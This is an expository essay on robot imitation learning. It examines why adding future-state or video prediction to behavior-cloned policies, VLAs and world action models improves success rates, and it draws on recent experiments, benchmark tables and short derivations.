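Adding prediction to a cloned robot policy can improve it for reasons other than the plain policy's lack of a forward model. Several recent experiments help to identify these reasons.

One family of methods, predictive inverse dynamics models, splits the policy in two. A state predictor guesses where the demonstrator would be a moment later, and an inverse model chooses the action that leads there. Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, explain the benefit as a trade between variance and bias. Suppose a demonstrator at a junction turns left (−1) or right (+1) equally often. From the present state alone, the best single guess is 0, with a squared error of 1. Someone who also knows the next state can name the turn exactly. In general, knowing the true next state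 s' reduces the expected squared error by

Δ = E_s[ Var( E[a | s, s'] ) ],

where the variance is over the next states that might follow s. Δ is zero where the next state adds nothing to the best guess, for instance because the demonstrator always does the same thing.

When the robot acts, it has only a predicted next state, and errors in that prediction add bias. If the added squared bias is at most Δ and the two methods are otherwise equally biased, the split policy needs no more demonstrations than a plain clone. In four navigation tasks on a flat map, plain clones needed on average about three times as many human demonstrations as split policies, and up to five times as many. In a 3D video game, the split policy reached 87% of the game's milestones after training on 15 demonstrations, while the clone needed 25 to reach 81%.

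The state predictors in these experiments were not trained. On the map, the predictor looked up the most similar recorded state with the same current goal and returned the state that came next in that recording. In the video game, it read successive states from a single recording. Neither predictor took an action as input, so neither was a forward model. Looking up recorded states was enough to produce the gain. The inverse model did learn which actions connect states, but it used the predicted state mainly near the goals, where people's actions varied. Elsewhere it behaved much like an ordinary behavior-cloning policy. Some of the gain may also come from following one recorded future instead of averaging several. A flow-matching policy can avoid this averaging without predicting a state.

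Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, prove that the two approaches have the same limit. With unlimited data and large enough networks, the split policy becomes

Σ_s' P(s' | s) · P(a | s, s') = π(a | s),

which is the demonstrator's policy, and plain cloning recovers it too. The advantage is therefore one of efficiency. Morin and colleagues attribute it to inverse models being simpler and less random than policies. In a maze, a step of one square to the right means that the action was "right", wherever it happened, whereas a policy has to know the way out.

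A state predictor can also train on extra videos that have no record of the actions. In a variant that Morin and colleagues tested, the inverse model labels such videos with actions, and an ordinary clone then trains on those labels. The final policy has no predictor and trains without a prediction loss, but the extra data let it clearly beat a clone trained on the original labeled data in 9 of 16 simple video games.

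Another experiment used a single network that could either output an action directly or predict future images and then infer the action. Predicting the images first worked as well or better, with the same weights. A policy that outputs actions directly can therefore perform worse than one that predicts first, even though the network contains the predictive information.

### Prediction as a way to learn better features

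A prediction loss might also help because it trains the network to represent the present scene well. Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023) compared several losses for this purpose in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*. They trained image encoders on demonstrations of many simulated tasks, froze them, and then trained a small policy on their outputs, using a few demonstrations of one task.

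Of the losses compared, only the one that trains an inverse model consistently beat training from scratch. Encoders trained on forward prediction of the next image fitted their training data but generalized poorly, apparently because they kept too much irrelevant detail. Encoders trained by cloning or with an inverse model were the best at recovering the simulator's true state, including the positions of objects. So cloning, without any prediction loss, can teach a network a good description of the current state, which a forward model would need as input.

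Cloning did much worse when the images did not reveal the task. A regression clone then averages the actions for different tasks, and representing the scene does little to reduce its training error. An inverse model avoids this problem because its input shows which way the arm moved. VLAs receive an instruction that names the task, so the problem should affect them less.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, adding prediction to VLAs in four ways. The most robust method used a separate module that predicts features of the camera images up to 16 steps ahead and passes its internal activations to the part of the network that generates actions. They then removed elements of this method one at a time and tested each version on LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark with seven kinds of change to familiar tasks.

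| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain policy | 71.8% |
| With the added module and its image features, but no prediction loss | 73.6% |
| Same, trained to reproduce features of the current image | 74.0% |
| Same, trained to predict features of future images | 76.2% |

Half of the gain of 4.4 percentage points remains when the module has no information about the future to learn from. The other half seems to come from learning about the future. But the module never receives the robot's action, and its targets are the images that followed the demonstrator's actions, so it learns on-policy prediction. Even if the plain policy lacked what the module supplies, that would show only that it lacked accurate forecasts of successful behavior.

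Prediction helped most on long tasks. In a simulation of a two-armed robot, it raised success by 17 to 26 percentage points on the longest tasks and by 6 to 9 on the shortest. It also helped when objects moved across the table by themselves, raising success from 10.6% to as much as 15.5%. Anticipating such motion requires a world model, but not a forward model of the robot's own actions.

The results for π0.5 are the clearest sign that a gain from adding prediction doesn't prove a policy lacked a forward model. On the same two-armed tasks, two ways of adding prediction raised π0.5's success by 2.2 and 2.6 points, one lowered it by 0.4, and one lowered it by 5.5. If the gains proved that π0.5 had no forward model, the losses would presumably be evidence that it had one. Ma and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation for the largest loss, which is that the new training target distorted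 features π0.5 had already learned.

### Prediction while the robot acts

A better test is to train with the prediction loss but skip the prediction when the robot acts. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this with a world action model, a policy built on a pretrained video generator and trained to produce both future video and actions. The policy succeeded in 91.8% of attempts on the two-armed tasks without generating video, about as often as two versions that generated the future video first (90.6% and 91.3%). Removing the video loss from training lowered success to 83.8%. These results suggest that the loss helped mainly by improving the network's features.

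*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that this holds only under familiar conditions. The study compared matched policies that chose actions with or without access to a representation of the future.

| Test | With the future | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus changes | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
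| New tasks, seen only in videos without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

In the last test, both policies' video components had been trained on the new tasks, but only the first policy could use that training to act successfully. *iWAM* (2026) likewise concludes that the video generator's knowledge carries over to unseen settings, but that a policy conditioned only on the current observation uses it poorly. A network can thus learn much about what will happen while the part that chooses actions benefits little.

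The video component normally generates future frames by starting from random noise and removing it over ten passes. Zhou and colleagues stopped it after one pass, when the frames were still pure noise, and kept nearly all of the benefit. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points in any setting.

The policy may still rely on a prediction. The video component trains to output the noise ε minus the future frames y. When its input contains only noise and the present observation o, its best output is

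ε − E[y | o],

and to produce this it has to estimate the average future. One pass could therefore provide a rough forecast without a finished video. But the forecast does not depend on a proposed action, so it is still only on-policy prediction.
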